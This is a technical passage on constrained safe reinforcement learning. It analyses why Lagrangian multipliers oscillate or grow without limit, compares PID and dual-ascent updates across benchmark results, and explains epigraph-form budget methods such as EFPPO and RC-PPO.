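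Other guarantees have similar gaps. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, bound how far the best multiplier seen during training is from optimal, measured by the upper bound that multiplier gives. Their bound includes a term proportional to the multiplier's step size and the average error remaining after optimising the policy at each step, and it does not cover the last policy.

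Several convergence proofs assume that the multiplier moves much more slowly than the policy, so that the policy has almost finished adapting before the penalty changes. By Baelde's condition, this removes the oscillation when the return is curved enough, but the policy then spends a long time over the limit while the multiplier rises. Software libraries use the opposite setting. In three reference implementations, Baelde found that the default step size for the multiplier was 117 to 167 times that of the policy. Those ratios are upper bounds, but the proofs assume a ratio far below 1.

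Some theorems do cover the last policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites two, by Ding and colleagues (2023) and Montenegro and colleagues (2024), both for regularised versions of the method. In the small example, regularisation can mean changing the multiplier update to λ′ = x − 1 − τλ, which makes the multiplier decay at rate τ. This gives z″ + τz′ + z = 0, where z is the distance from the new resting point. The oscillation dies out, but x settles at 1 + τ, which is over the limit. The designer can tighten the limit to compensate, but in general the offset is τ times the right multiplier, which is unknown.

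Another approach is to give the policy more information. If the current multiplier is one of its inputs, the policy in the two-behaviour example can learn both behaviours and switch between them as the multiplier changes during a run. This switching lets a long enough run meet the limit on average. Sauté RL, a 2022 method, instead adds the remaining cost budget to the state. In experiments by Yu, Song and colleagues, its PPO version met a limit of 25 on all five locomotion tasks. On HASARD, a benchmark in which the agent sees only a first-person camera view, it exceeded the limit in 11 of 18 settings, once with a cost of 424 against a limit of 50.

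### Late measurements and moving targets

In practice the learner has to estimate the cost from completed episodes, and the estimate is both noisy and late. Lateness directly counteracts friction. If the multiplier in the small example responds to the violation from a short time δ ago, then λ′ ≈ z − δz′, and the equation becomes

z″ − δz′ + z = 0.

The friction is now negative, so the swings grow. To stop them, the proportional gain K has to exceed δ. Simultaneous updates make the swings grow for the same reason, with a delay of one step. But a proportional term also passes every random jump in the cost estimate straight into the penalty, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the estimate first, which adds delay. In one of Baelde's experiments, averaging the measured cost over ten steps roughly halved the damping.

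The critic adds its own lag if it learns the penalised reward r − λc as a single quantity. Consider a state with a future return of 10 and a future cost of 4. At λ = 1, the correct value is 6. If λ rises to 2, the correct value falls to 2, but the critic keeps estimating about 6 until it retrains. Two separate critics would still estimate 10 and 4, and the actor could combine them using the current λ. *Why Dedicated Critics* (2026) proves that a single mixed critic is biased because of this drift and that separate critics avoid the bias. In its power-system simulations with several constraints, only the version with separate critics satisfied them. Stooke and colleagues had already separated the two for the same reason in 2020.

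Changing the multiplier λ also changes the best learning rate for the policy, because a larger λ makes the gradient larger and the same rate then produces bigger steps. On a simulated car task, Chen and colleagues found that a rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when λ was fixed at 1, but worse at λ = 5. Their algorithm lowers the rate as λ rises. Stooke and colleagues divide the objective by 1 + λ, which has a similar effect.

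Baelde studies a subtler problem that arises when the environment changes over time. The policy update usually relies on a learned cost critic, while the multiplier update uses the cost just measured. When conditions change, the measured cost changes at once but the critic lags behind. If the policy's influence on cost rises and falls at about twice the natural frequency of the policy–multiplier loop, this mismatch feeds energy into the oscillation, much as a rider pumps a swing by moving twice per cycle. With a = c = 1 and a multiplier step 100 times the policy step, a mismatch of 18% is enough to make the oscillation grow. When the two steps are equal, the mismatch must be nearly as large as possible.

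The test used soft actor–critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored past experience, on a one-step problem whose cost varied periodically by 40%. Across five frequencies, plain dual ascent locked into the resonance in 29 of 50 runs. When the cost critic also received the phase of the cycle, so that both updates reflected the same conditions, none of 75 runs locked in, including 25 at the same five frequencies. A PID version locked in in just 2 of 50 runs, although Baelde's linear analysis predicted it would fail at the worst frequency. That analysis leaves out the floor at λ = 0, which suppressed the resonance.

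The average constraint held even in the locked runs, but return was lower, at 0.227 compared with 0.248 without the periodic change. The motivation for this work is online advertising, where demand follows a daily cycle. Standard robot benchmarks have no such cycle, so resonance probably doesn't explain the oscillations seen there. The large step-size ratio and the delayed measurements are more likely explanations.

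### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

The *Case Study* from OmniSafe, a widely used software library, reports that PPO-Lagrangian tends to reach high rewards but its cost swings widely during training, and that a PID multiplier markedly reduces the worst peaks. Spoor and colleagues ran the largest comparison of multiplier updates covered here and examined the policies at the end of training.

They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four navigation tasks, a simple robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the other four, simulated bodies with legs run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. On each task they first trained PPO with 25 fixed penalty weights from 0.1 to 10. They then trained it to meet each of two cost limits per task, setting the weight in three ways: fixing it at the value the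 first experiment suggested for that limit, adjusting it by dual ascent (a gradient update), and adjusting it by a PID update. They ran each configuration with ten random seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

Plotting return against cost for the 25 fixed weights gives a frontier, which shows how much return is lost with each reduction in cost. Its shape varied widely between tasks. On the circling task, return fell steeply as cost dropped below about 20 but rose little as cost increased beyond that. On the button task, the frontier was close to a straight line. For the one-legged hopper, it was steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and steep again beyond that. A limit of 25 can therefore be more demanding on one task than on another, and a method that looks best at one limit may not be best at a different limit.

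The best fixed penalty weight depended on both the task and the cost limit. At a limit of 25, it was 0.73 for pushing a box and 4.33 for pressing buttons. At a limit of 10, these rose to 2.24 and 7.95. The experiments balanced the reward and cost gradients, so differences in units don't explain why the best weights differed.

The table gives the mean cost over the last 5% of training. The tight limit is 10 for navigation and 25 for running, and the loose limit is 25 for navigation and 400 for running. An asterisk marks a mean above the limit.

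| Task | Tight: fixed | Tight: gradient | Tight: PID | Loose: fixed | Loose: gradient | Loose: PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 3.9 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5* | 25.5* | 25.5* | 30.8* |
| PointButton1 | 11.4* | 7.8 | 15.6* | 14.1 | 26.7* | 24.9 |
| PointPush1 | 11.9* | 8.9 | 10.7* | 28.1* | 25.4* | 20.4 |
| Hopper | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6* | 428.9* | 357.8 | 347.5 |
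| Walker2d | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8* | 410.2* | 381.7 | 417.8* |
| HalfCheetah | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 | 283.8 | 315.4 | 387.0 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 27.8* | 18.6 | 506.3* | 323.5 | 376.7 |

The gradient update met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings, while the PID update and the fixed weight each met it in 9. Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update had the highest return in seven settings, the PID update in six and the fixed weight in two. No method met the limit of 25 on PointGoal1, although two exceeded it by only about 0.5.

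Many of the means come from seeds with widely different results. With the fixed weight, runs on HalfCheetah averaged a cost of 284 against a limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have far exceeded the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. The fixed weight's misses also show how sharply cost can depend on λ. The weight came from a smoothed curve averaged over seeds, and where cost changes steeply with λ, a small error in the weight changes the cost a lot.

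These results are only weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried just one PID setting, K_P = K_I = 0.0001 with no derivative term, which they describe as the most common in practice. When the two gains are equal, the proportional term adds only as much to the multiplier as the integral term adds in one update. In the runs by Stooke and colleagues with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, it added as much as the integral term would in 100 updates. The setting that Spoor and colleagues tested therefore had almost no damping and was close to dual ascent with a very small step.

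The PID controller may also have raised the penalty too slowly. On PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the best fixed weight was 4.67, and the multiplier started at 1. If the multiplier changes once per epoch, the excess cost must average 21 over all 1,750 epochs for the integral term to bring it to 4.67. The final excess was 17.5, so the penalty may still have been climbing when training stopped. The PID policy's return was 22.3, compared with 6.6 for the gradient update, which fits this explanation because a policy trained with too small a penalty would earn a high return. The study is good evidence that the common PID setting is unreliable, but it does not test whether well-chosen damping works.

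### Remedies proposed in late 2026

Structural dual adaptation, the method of Yu, Song and colleagues, does away with the running sum. After each batch of episodes, it computes a new multiplier by minimising a function of λ alone. Minimising the ordinary Lagrangian with the policy held fixed would give an all-or-nothing answer, because λ(d − c) is smallest at λ = 0 if the mean cost c is below the limit and at the largest allowed λ if c is above it. The new function adds a quadratic term λ²/2β, which makes the response gradual, and a term that gives more weight to the costs of episodes with high penalised returns. If the multiplier lies strictly between 0 and its maximum, it satisfies

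λ = β (c + m − d),

where m is the weighted mean cost.

If every episode has the same cost, then m = c and λ = β(2c − d). With β = 0.1 and d = 25, the penalty starts at half the limit, a cost of 12.5, and reaches 2.5 at the limit. This is essentially a proportional controller with a target below the limit and no integral term to correct a persistent error. If a task needs a multiplier larger than 2.5, the cost settles above the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues bound this violation for problems small enough to store the policy in a table. They also prove that the last policy converges in such problems if the policy and multiplier do not respond too strongly to each other, but the theorem does not extend to neural networks.

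In the experiments, the new method kept costs much steadier. On the Ant running task, with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian was over the limit in 38.7% of logged training updates and the new method in 6.7%. On Walker2d, the figures were 41.7% and 13.0%. The new method's multiplier moved about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so the steadier cost evidently doesn't come from a smoother multiplier. Starting the penalty early, at half the limit, explains only part of the improvement. A simpler variant that did this without the adaptive term was over the limit in 24.8% of updates on Ant.

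On HASARD, structural dual adaptation was the only method to meet the limit on average in all 18 settings. PID control missed it in nine, but never by more than 5%, as expected of a method that aims at the limit itself. The comparison of rewards is less clear because the baseline figures came from archived runs. In one setting, structural dual adaptation scored 19.5, twice the 9.7 of PPO with no constraint, but differences in implementation may have contributed.

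When the policy is safe, dual ascent lowers the multiplier λ, and the reward then pulls the policy back over the limit. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) addresses this half of the cycle by keeping λ and adding a second multiplier, μ, that never falls. In each training state where the cost critic predicts a cost above the limit, the algorithm tries small random changes to the action, picks one that lowers the predicted excess without changing the action much, and pulls the policy towards it with strength μ. μ grows whenever such a correction exists and otherwise stays the same, so the full pull returns as soon as the policy exceeds the limit again.

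They tested SAC and TD3, another algorithm that learns from stored experience, on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. Both versions of the new method kept the average cost within the limit on every task. Across the 16 combinations of task and algorithm, the dual-ascent baselines exceeded the limit in 7 and the PID baselines in 5. They also tried limits of 15 and 5 on four of the tasks. The most extreme result was on the hopper task with a limit of 5, where TD3 ended at an average cost of 390 with dual ascent and 0.5 with the new method, which also had a slightly higher return.

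The costs are low partly because the method is conservative. With a limit of 25, the SAC version's average cost never exceeded 14.4, and on two of the three navigation tasks it earned slightly less reward than SAC with dual ascent, which exceeded the limit on both. But on Walker2d it earned about three times as much, 2,831 compared with 921, at a cost of 1.5 instead of 27. Since μ can only rise, a critic that overestimates cost would keep pushing the policy away from actions that are within the limit. Liu and colleagues use measured costs to correct the critic's average error, but a single correction for the whole batch cannot remove errors that differ from state to state.

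## Zero tolerance and unavoidable violations: why the penalty can grow without limit

When the cost limit d is zero, the multiplier λ can rise but, unlike an oscillating multiplier, can never fall. Dual ascent adds α(J_C − d) to λ at every update, and a cost such as max(h, 0) is never negative, so with d = 0 no update can reduce λ. Each violation during training leaves λ a little higher, and later safe behaviour can't lower it. Damping doesn't fix this, because the multiplier isn't oscillating.

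Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, trained several standard algorithms with a limit of zero on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four of them, a robot pushes a box or drives to goals among many hazards. On these four, PPO-Lagrangian completed only 45% to 65% of episodes without a violation. The version with a PID multiplier completed 69% to 81%, but its average reward was negative on all four. Wagner and colleagues argue that a multiplier that can only rise makes the outcome depend on its initial value. If that value is too small, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it is too large, the policy stays overcautious permanently. Other causes probably contribute, since no method they tested came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks. They also blame rare cost signals and noisy gradients.

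### The missing room below the limit

Convergence proofs for multiplier methods usually assume that some policy stays below the limit by a margin δ > 0, so that J_C ≤ d − δ. This assumption, called *Slater's condition*, keeps the optimal multiplier finite. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists it among the standard assumptions.

Let λ* be the optimal multiplier and J* the best return within the limit. At λ*, no policy has a Lagrangian above J*. A policy with return J₀ and room δ has a Lagrangian of at least J₀ + λ*δ, so

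λ* ≤ (J* − J₀)/δ.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves this bound for returns between 0 and 1, where it becomes 1/δ. The multiplier need not exceed 10 when the room is 0.1, or 1,000 when it is 0.001. When the limit is zero, there is no room because no policy has a negative cost, so the bound no longer applies.

Losing the bound doesn't prove that the multiplier must go to infinity. That depends on how the cost behaves close to zero.

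### Two toy problems

Suppose the task is to maximise x subject to x² ≤ 0, so that only x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 together, that is x = 0, will do. The penalised objective x − λx² peaks at

x = 1/(2λ),

which is above 0 for every finite λ. Close to zero the penalty is flatter than the reward, so a small enough violation always pays. If x adapts fully after each update, λ rises by α/(4λ²) each time. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at λ = 1, it reaches about 9 after 10,000 updates and 42 after a million. The violation is then still 0.012.

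If the constraint is instead max(0, x) ≤ 0, the penalised objective has slope 1 − λ above zero, so for any λ above 1 the best x is exactly 0. Optimisation theorists call such a penalty *exact*. Dolgopolik (2019), in *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II*, defines an exact penalty as one with a finite weight beyond which the penalised and constrained problems have the same best solutions.

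Dual ascent still overshoots in the second problem. While x is above 0, the pair (x, λ) moves along a circle around (0, 1), as in the previous section's example, but λ now stops changing when x reaches zero instead of coming back down. Any λ above 1 would be enough, but the worse the early policies are, the larger the final penalty. A run that starts at x = 1 and λ = 0 ends with λ = 2.4, and one that starts at x = 10 and λ = 0 ends with λ = 11.

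An averaged violation cost can resemble either problem. Suppose x must stay below a bound w that varies evenly between 0 and 1 from run to run, and the learner must choose one x for all runs. The violation in each run, max(0, x − w), has a kink, but the average violation, x²/2, is smooth. The penalised optimum is x = 1/λ, so again no finite weight is enough. With an indicator cost, the average is the share of runs with w below x, which is x itself, so any λ above 1 works. But if tight runs are rare, with a probability density of 2w, that share is x², which reproduces the first problem exactly.

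If a policy could observe w and choose a separate x for each run, each run would have its own kink, and any penalty weight above 1 would be enough. A neural network falls between this case and a single x for all runs, because it takes the state as input but uses the same parameters in every state.

Summing violations over time can also remove the kink. Take the cart's best safe plan from rest at p = 0, which ends with a stop exactly at the limit. If the cart begins braking a short time s too late and then moves back to p = 1, its return rises by about s, but its violation summed over time is only about 5.5 s^1.5. At s = 0.0001, the gain is 0.0001 and the summed violation is 0.0000055, so the delay still increases the penalised return when the penalty weight is 10. For any larger weight, a short enough delay has the same effect. With time steps of finite length, some finite weight is enough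 to prevent this, but that weight grows as the steps get shorter. Penalising the largest overshoot once works better, because that overshoot is about 2s and shrinks no faster than the gain.

Dolgopolik's theorems support this. For linear systems with convex constraints, a finite weight on the largest violation is enough if some trajectory keeps h strictly below 0 throughout. The result for the summed violation requires further conditions. Even a penalty on the largest violation can fail if the system starts exactly on the limit. In one such example, the only safe plan is to do nothing, and the reward is the squared effort added up over time. A push of strength n lasting 1/n² earns a reward of 1 but carries the system only 1/n past the limit, so for any finite weight, the penalty is smaller than the reward when n is large enough.

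*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is a practical example of the x² problem. Its method penalises squared violations, and its theorem guarantees only in the limit, as the penalty weight goes to infinity, that the policy meets the constraint at every step.

### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the best counter-argument. It treats entering a forbidden state as the end of the run and applies a single penalty, however small the violation. It assumes that the dynamics are deterministic, that every starting state is feasible, and that a system which leaves the feasible set reaches a forbidden state within T steps. Under these conditions, for any penalty above some finite threshold, every optimal policy is safe and achieves the highest return possible for a safe policy.

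A safe policy that starts inside the feasible set never incurs the penalty, so its value doesn't depend on the penalty's size. Once outside the set, the system incurs the penalty within T steps whatever it does, and discounting multiplies that penalty by at least γᵀ. Raising the penalty therefore lowers the value of every state outside the set, and a large enough penalty makes leaving worse than staying.

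The factor γᵀ also makes the required penalty grow quickly with T. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 25 for T = 20, 177 for T = 100 and 15,300 for T = 500.

The penalty needed also depends on the reward. In one of their examples, a satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only at its target equilibrium, any penalty above zero makes it safe. If it earns the reward anywhere near the target altitude, regardless of speed, the penalty has to be at least 111, because the satellite can collect rewards on its way to a crash it can no longer avoid.

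Even simple models can lack a finite time limit T. One example is an unstable system with x′ = x + u, |u| ≤ 1 and a forbidden region from x = 2 onwards. At x = 1, full effort (u = −1) just holds the system in place. From x = 1 + ε, full effort delays failure for a time ln(1/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that smooth models often behave like this, though they suspect that real systems fail sooner than such models predict. They also leave open whether the result carries over to deep reinforcement learning, where changing a neural network's value for an infeasible state also changes its values for feasible ones.

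The guarantee is weaker still for algorithms such as SAC, which reward the policy for varying its actions. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the analysis to these algorithms, for which a finite penalty makes the policy safe only up to a chosen tolerance. With a violation limit of zero, the multiplier λ can therefore keep rising after the intended actions have become safe, because random variation around them still causes occasional violations.

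A growing multiplier does not always harm training. *EigenSafe* (2025) uses a single multiplier, although its theory calls for one that varies with state and action, and reports that the multiplier grew large enough during training to enforce the constraint. If the weight needed is moderate and violations stop soon after λ passes it, it may do no harm that λ cannot fall.

### Starts from which no policy is safe

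All of this assumes zero cost is possible. The cart cannot achieve this from one in twelve of its starting states, and for those states the shape of the penalty makes no difference.

Suppose the cost is the largest violation in a run. For a cart moving right at speed v, the smallest achievable violation runs evenly from 0 to v²/2 across a strip of positions v²/2 wide, which contributes v⁴/8. Adding up over all speeds from 0 to 1 gives 1/40, and the leftward-moving starts contribute another 1/40. Dividing by the area of the square, 4, gives

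mean violation ≥ 1/80 = 0.0125

for every policy, including a perfect one. With a step size of 0.1, λ rises by at least 0.00125 per update, or 12.5 in 10,000 updates. It doesn't slow down as the policy improves, since a perfect policy still has this cost.

Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, prove the same for individual states, showing that an infeasible state's own multiplier goes to infinity under dual ascent. They warn that continuing to optimise for infeasible starting states damages performance. If all starting states share a single multiplier, this damage extends to the feasible ones, because the infeasible ones increase the penalty for all of them.

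PID control doesn't help here. Once the cost has settled at a floor e, the derivative term is zero, the proportional term is a constant K_P·e, and the integral term grows by K_I·e with every update. Experiments by So and Fan, which set the limit to zero and included tasks with possibly infeasible starts, showed much the same. The multiplier did not oscillate, so there was nothing to damp. Tuning the three coefficients only changed how fast the multiplier rose before it destabilised training.

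### What a large multiplier does to training

An oversized penalty can be harmless in exact arithmetic, but training works with gradients and estimates. As So and Fan point out, the policy's gradient, and therefore its steps, grow in proportion to λ wherever the policy still violates the constraint.

Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as Stooke and colleagues do, keeps the steps small but reduces the weight of the task gradient. At λ = 12.5 the task gradient has 7% of its original weight, and at λ = 99 it has 1%. The policy then hardly learns the task. Since λ never falls, the imbalance gets worse the longer training lasts.

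A large λ also causes problems for the critic if it learns reward and penalty as one quantity. With λ = 100 and violations of up to 1, its targets include penalties of up to 100. An error of 1% of that range is 1, which is enough to hide a difference of 0.5 between the returns of two safe actions. Using separate critics for reward and penalty avoids this problem, but not the problem with the policy's gradient.

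A large penalty weight can cause problems even when it is fixed. On a task where the same action was optimal in every state, So and Fan found that PPO's task cost was 26% higher with a penalty weight of 10 than with a weight of 1. They attribute this to the critic having to fit large costs in the unsafe region and tiny ones near the goal. On a one-legged hopper, the same increase in weight also made the policy less safe, cutting the share of safe runs from 68% to 4%. They suspect that the large costs destabilised training.

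### Caps, relaxed limits and selected starts

The simplest fix is to cap the multiplier. In the cart example, a cap of 100 takes effect after at most 80,000 updates. From then on the method is a fixed penalty of 100, so the designer is again choosing the weight by hand.

A very small step size for λ has almost the same effect as a cap. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, found a step size of 0.0000001 in the official code of a widely used method for several cooperating agents. At an average cost of 1, λ would need ten million updates to rise by 1, so its starting value decides the result. In one task, three agents had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals. They left one agent behind when λ started at 1 and ignored the goals when it started at 5. When Zhang, So and colleagues raised the step size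 to 0.003, the smallest at which the method did not disregard safety, training became less stable.

A small positive limit restores Slater's condition if all starting states are feasible, because a policy with zero cost then has slack equal to the limit. But the policy may use that slack. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15, the existing algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks without earning substantially more reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

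Infeasible starts make the limit even harder to choose. For the cart, a limit of 0.01 is below the floor of 0.0125, so λ still grows forever, only more slowly. A limit of 0.02 is achievable, but it allows 0.0075 of avoidable violation, enough for one run in a hundred to overshoot by 0.75. The limit should equal the floor, but for most systems the floor is unknown.

A designer can also drop the clipping and constrain the average safety value instead of the average violation. Safe runs then have negative values, so λ can fall again. But a run that stays far from the limit can offset one that crosses it. Peng and colleagues found this safety compensation in language-model training.

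Training only from starts known to be feasible removes the floor and matches the assumptions of Massiani and colleagues. It doesn't restore Slater's condition, so with a limit of zero λ still can't fall. It also requires knowledge of the feasible set, which is usually part of what the designer hoped to learn. A cautious estimate of that set excludes useful starts. For example, keeping only the starts from which the cart can stop with half-strength braking removes a sixth of all starts, half of which were feasible. The policy then gets less practice near the boundary, where mistakes are most serious, and none at limiting the damage when a disturbance pushes the system past it.

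## Searching over a task-cost budget instead of a penalty weight

The *epigraph form*, a standard technique in optimisation, replaces the penalty weight with a budget for the task cost. For a given budget, one checks whether any policy can satisfy the constraint while keeping the task cost within the budget, and then searches for the smallest budget for which such a policy exists. In 2023, So and Fan brought this idea to deep reinforcement learning.

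### Swapping the weight for a budget

Let J(x) be the task cost and h(x) ≤ 0 the constraint. Minimising J under the constraint is the same as minimising a number z that J may not exceed:

minimise z subject to h(x) ≤ 0 and J(x) ≤ z.

Both conditions hold exactly when the larger of h(x) and J(x) − z is at most 0. An x that satisfies them exists if the lowest possible value of that maximum is at most 0. The problem becomes

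minimise z subject to minₓ max{ h(x), J(x) − z } ≤ 0.

The inner problem, over x, is unconstrained, and the outer problem has one unknown, z. The two forms have the same solution even if J and h are not convex.

Suppose J = (x − 2)² and the constraint is x ≤ 1, so h = x − 1. The solution is x = 1, at a cost of 1. For x below 2, h rises with x and J falls, so the maximum is lowest where x − 1 equals (x − 2)² − z, which is at

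x = (5 − √(5 + 4z))/2.

At z = 0.25, x is 1.275 and the inner value is 0.275, which is positive, so the budget is too small. At z = 4, x is 0.209 and the inner value is −0.791. That budget is large enough, but x has a task cost of 3.2 and satisfies the constraint by more than required. Bisection tries the midpoint, 2.125, and then 1.19, which are both large enough. It then tries 0.72 and 0.95, which are both too small, and converges to z = 1. After 20 halvings, the remaining interval is about 0.000004 wide.

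The Lagrangian of the same problem is (x − 2)² + λ(x − 1). Its slope is 2(x − 2) + λ, which is zero at x = 1 if λ = 2. In the inner problem at z = 1, each gradient descent step reduces whichever term is larger. Near x = 1, h has slope 1 and J has slope −2, so descent takes about two steps on h for every step on J. This ratio equals the multiplier λ, but the algorithm never has to store or adjust λ.

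The multiplier λ scales the constraint's gradient, while the budget z is only added to a term and vanishes on differentiation. At x = 1.5, the Lagrangian's slope is λ − 1, which is 1 at λ = 2 and 99 at λ = 100. The slope of the maximum is either 1 or −1 for any budget. A wrong z still leads to the wrong x, but it doesn't make the gradient steps larger. This is a considerable advantage when the cost limit is zero, because λ can then only rise.

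The epigraph form also gives a single solution in two problems where the Lagrangian does not. In the problem of maximising x subject to x ≤ 1, dual ascent circled the solution without converging. With J = −x and z = −1, the inner objective is max{x − 1, 1 − x}, or |x − 1|, which is lowest only at x = 1. In the example with a fast behaviour (return 10, cost 50) and a slow one (return 4, cost 0), dual ascent alternated between the two. If the policy chooses the fast behaviour with probability p, then with a cost limit of 25 and z = −7 the inner objective is max{50p − 25, 3 − 6p}, which is lowest only at p = 0.5, the best policy.

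### The budget as part of the state

In a control problem, J is the sum of a task cost l(x) ≥ 0 over the run, where l is zero at the goal. The constraint term is the largest h on the run, which is the safety value. The inner problem is then

V(x, z) = min over π of max{ maxₖ h(xₖ), Σₖ l(xₖ) − z }.

An ordinary critic cannot learn this quantity, because it combines a maximum over time with a sum over time. So and Fan's solution is to make the remaining budget an extra state variable, which shrinks as the system spends it:

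z′ = z − l(x)

V(x, z) = minᵤ max{ h(x), V(x′, z′) }.

Sauté RL also adds a remaining budget to the state, but its budget is for violations, whereas this one is for the task.

Suppose that along one run h is −0.4, then −0.1, then stays at −0.3, and that l is 0.5, then 0.3, then stays at 0. The total of l is 0.8, so a budget of 1 leaves 0.2 unused, and the run's value is the larger of −0.1 and −0.2, which is −0.1. The budget is sufficient, and the closest approach to the limit determines the value. With a budget of 0.6, the run exceeds the budget by 0.2 and its value is 0.2, even though it is just as safe.

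From an infeasible start, V is positive for every budget z. If z is very large, the cost term becomes irrelevant and the policy minimises the largest violation, without needing a weight that grows without limit.

So and Fan's algorithm, EFPPO, first trains a policy and a critic with a modified version of PPO. Each training run starts from a random state with a random budget z between 0 and z_max, and both networks receive z as an input. Violations don't affect the budget during training, which avoids the feedback loop that makes dual ascent oscillate. The algorithm then fixes the policy, makes it always take its most likely action, and retrains the critic on this deterministic policy. For a sample of states, it uses bisection on the critic to find the smallest budget z* with V ≤ 0, and it trains another network to predict z* from the state. In use, the controller gets z* for the current state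 from this network and takes the action the policy chooses with that budget.

The designer still has to choose z_max, but this is easier than bounding a multiplier because z is in units of task cost. To set it, So and Fan train briefly, record the largest total cost so far and multiply it by about 1.5. Early policies are usually worse than the best one, so this tends to overestimate the best policy's cost, which is safer than underestimating it.

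If the system never settles at the goal, the total cost can be infinite. To keep it finite, So and Fan multiply both h and l at step k by γᵏ, with γ = 0.97, and the budget update becomes z′ = (z − l(x))/γ. Discounting makes distant violations very hard to detect, as it does in El-Hajj and colleagues' discounted value. This is a problem for the bisection, which depends on whether the critic's estimate is above or below zero.

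### Tests on a cart, a hopper and a fighter jet

So and Fan compared EFPPO with PPO using fixed penalty weights of 0, 1 and 10, and with PPO using a PID multiplier with a cost limit of zero and hand-tuned gains. They counted a run as safe if it never violated a constraint, and as reaching the goal if it stayed in the goal region for the last 50 steps.

The cart had to settle between p = 0.65 and p = 0.85 while keeping both |p| and |v| at or below 1. The one-legged hopper, which has 12 state variables, had to bring its torso into a narrow band of positions while staying high and nearly upright. The F-16, with 17 variables, had to settle at an altitude of 50 to 150 feet inside a corridor 400 feet wide.

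| Method | Cart: safe | Cart: at goal | Hopper: safe | Hopper: at goal | F-16: safe | F-16: at goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 55% | 100% | 0% | 89.3% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 61% | 100% | 67.6% | 66.1% | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Penalty weight 10 | 100% | 100% | 3.7% | 8.7% | 0% | 9.2% |
| PID multiplier | 100% | 100% | 72.4% | 8.7% | 82.7% | 1.2% |
| EFPPO | 100% | 100% | 83.3% | 84.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |

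On the cart, where every start was feasible, the methods that were always safe had similar average task costs, with EFPPO at 1.285, a penalty weight of 10 at 1.299 and the multiplier at 1.314. On the harder systems, the multiplier's policies almost never did the task, though they were about as safe as EFPPO's on the F-16 and somewhat less safe on the hopper.

The table doesn't show how many runs were both safe and at the goal. On the F-16, EFPPO's two rates imply that between 66.6% and 82.3% of its runs were both. The share is at most 65.7% for a penalty weight of 1 and at most 1.2% for the multiplier. On the hopper, the same calculation gives at least 67.6% for EFPPO and at most 66.1% for a weight of 1. EFPPO therefore had the best combined result on both systems, though its lead over the fixed penalty may have been small. A weight between 1 and 10 might also have done better than either.

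Because the feasible sets of the hopper and the F-16 are unknown, So and Fan drew the starts from a rough box, and some may have been infeasible. On the F-16, the same trained policy with a constant budget of 1.8 was safe in 85.6% of runs, so at least roughly that share of starts allowed a safe run of that length. It was at the goal in only 2.2% of runs, the same overcautious behaviour that z = 4 produced in the small example. With a constant budget of 0, it was safe in 79.2% of runs and at the goal in 83.7%. Searching for the right budget added only about three percentage points of safety over a budget of 0. Much of the improvement over the baselines may come from training on the maximum, which penalises a violation as soon as it exceeds the overspend, rather than from the search.

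So and Fan attribute the drop in safety from 85.6% to 82.3% to small errors in the network that predicts z*. In the small example, a budget that is 0.1 too low gives x = 1.034, which violates the constraint by about a third of the budget error. Multiplying h by 10 leaves the exact solution unchanged but cuts this violation to 0.008. The scale of h therefore still matters in practice, although the designer no longer has to get it exactly right.

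### Reaching a goal at the lowest cost

In many tasks the robot has to reach a goal safely while using as little energy as possible. To state this as a CMDP, the designer usually rewards arrival and caps the energy. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) points out that a cap that is too low makes the problem infeasible, while one that is too high lets the policy waste energy. The paper's algorithm, RC-PPO, searches for the cap.

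It adds two variables to the state. One is the remaining energy budget z. The other is a flag y, which changes from −1 to 1 when the system first enters a forbidden state and never changes back. A run succeeds if at some moment

max{ g(x), C·y, −z } ≤ 0,

where g(x) ≤ 0 at the goal and C is a positive constant. This requires the system to be at the goal, with no violation so far and no overspending. Training and the search for the smallest z then work much as in EFPPO.

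The usual alternative is to maximise a weighted sum of an arrival reward and energy use, but this can fail for every choice of weight. Suppose that arrival earns R, discounted at γ = 0.99 per step, and that energy use is not discounted. From a distant start, reaching the goal takes 50 steps and uses 20 units of energy, so the trip is worthwhile only if R is above 33. From a nearby start, one route takes 10 steps and uses 3 units, while another takes 20 steps and uses 1. Because of the discount, the faster, more wasteful route scores higher whenever R is above 23. Any R large enough to make the policy move from the distant start therefore also makes it waste energy from the nearby one. Choosing a separate budget for each state avoids this conflict.

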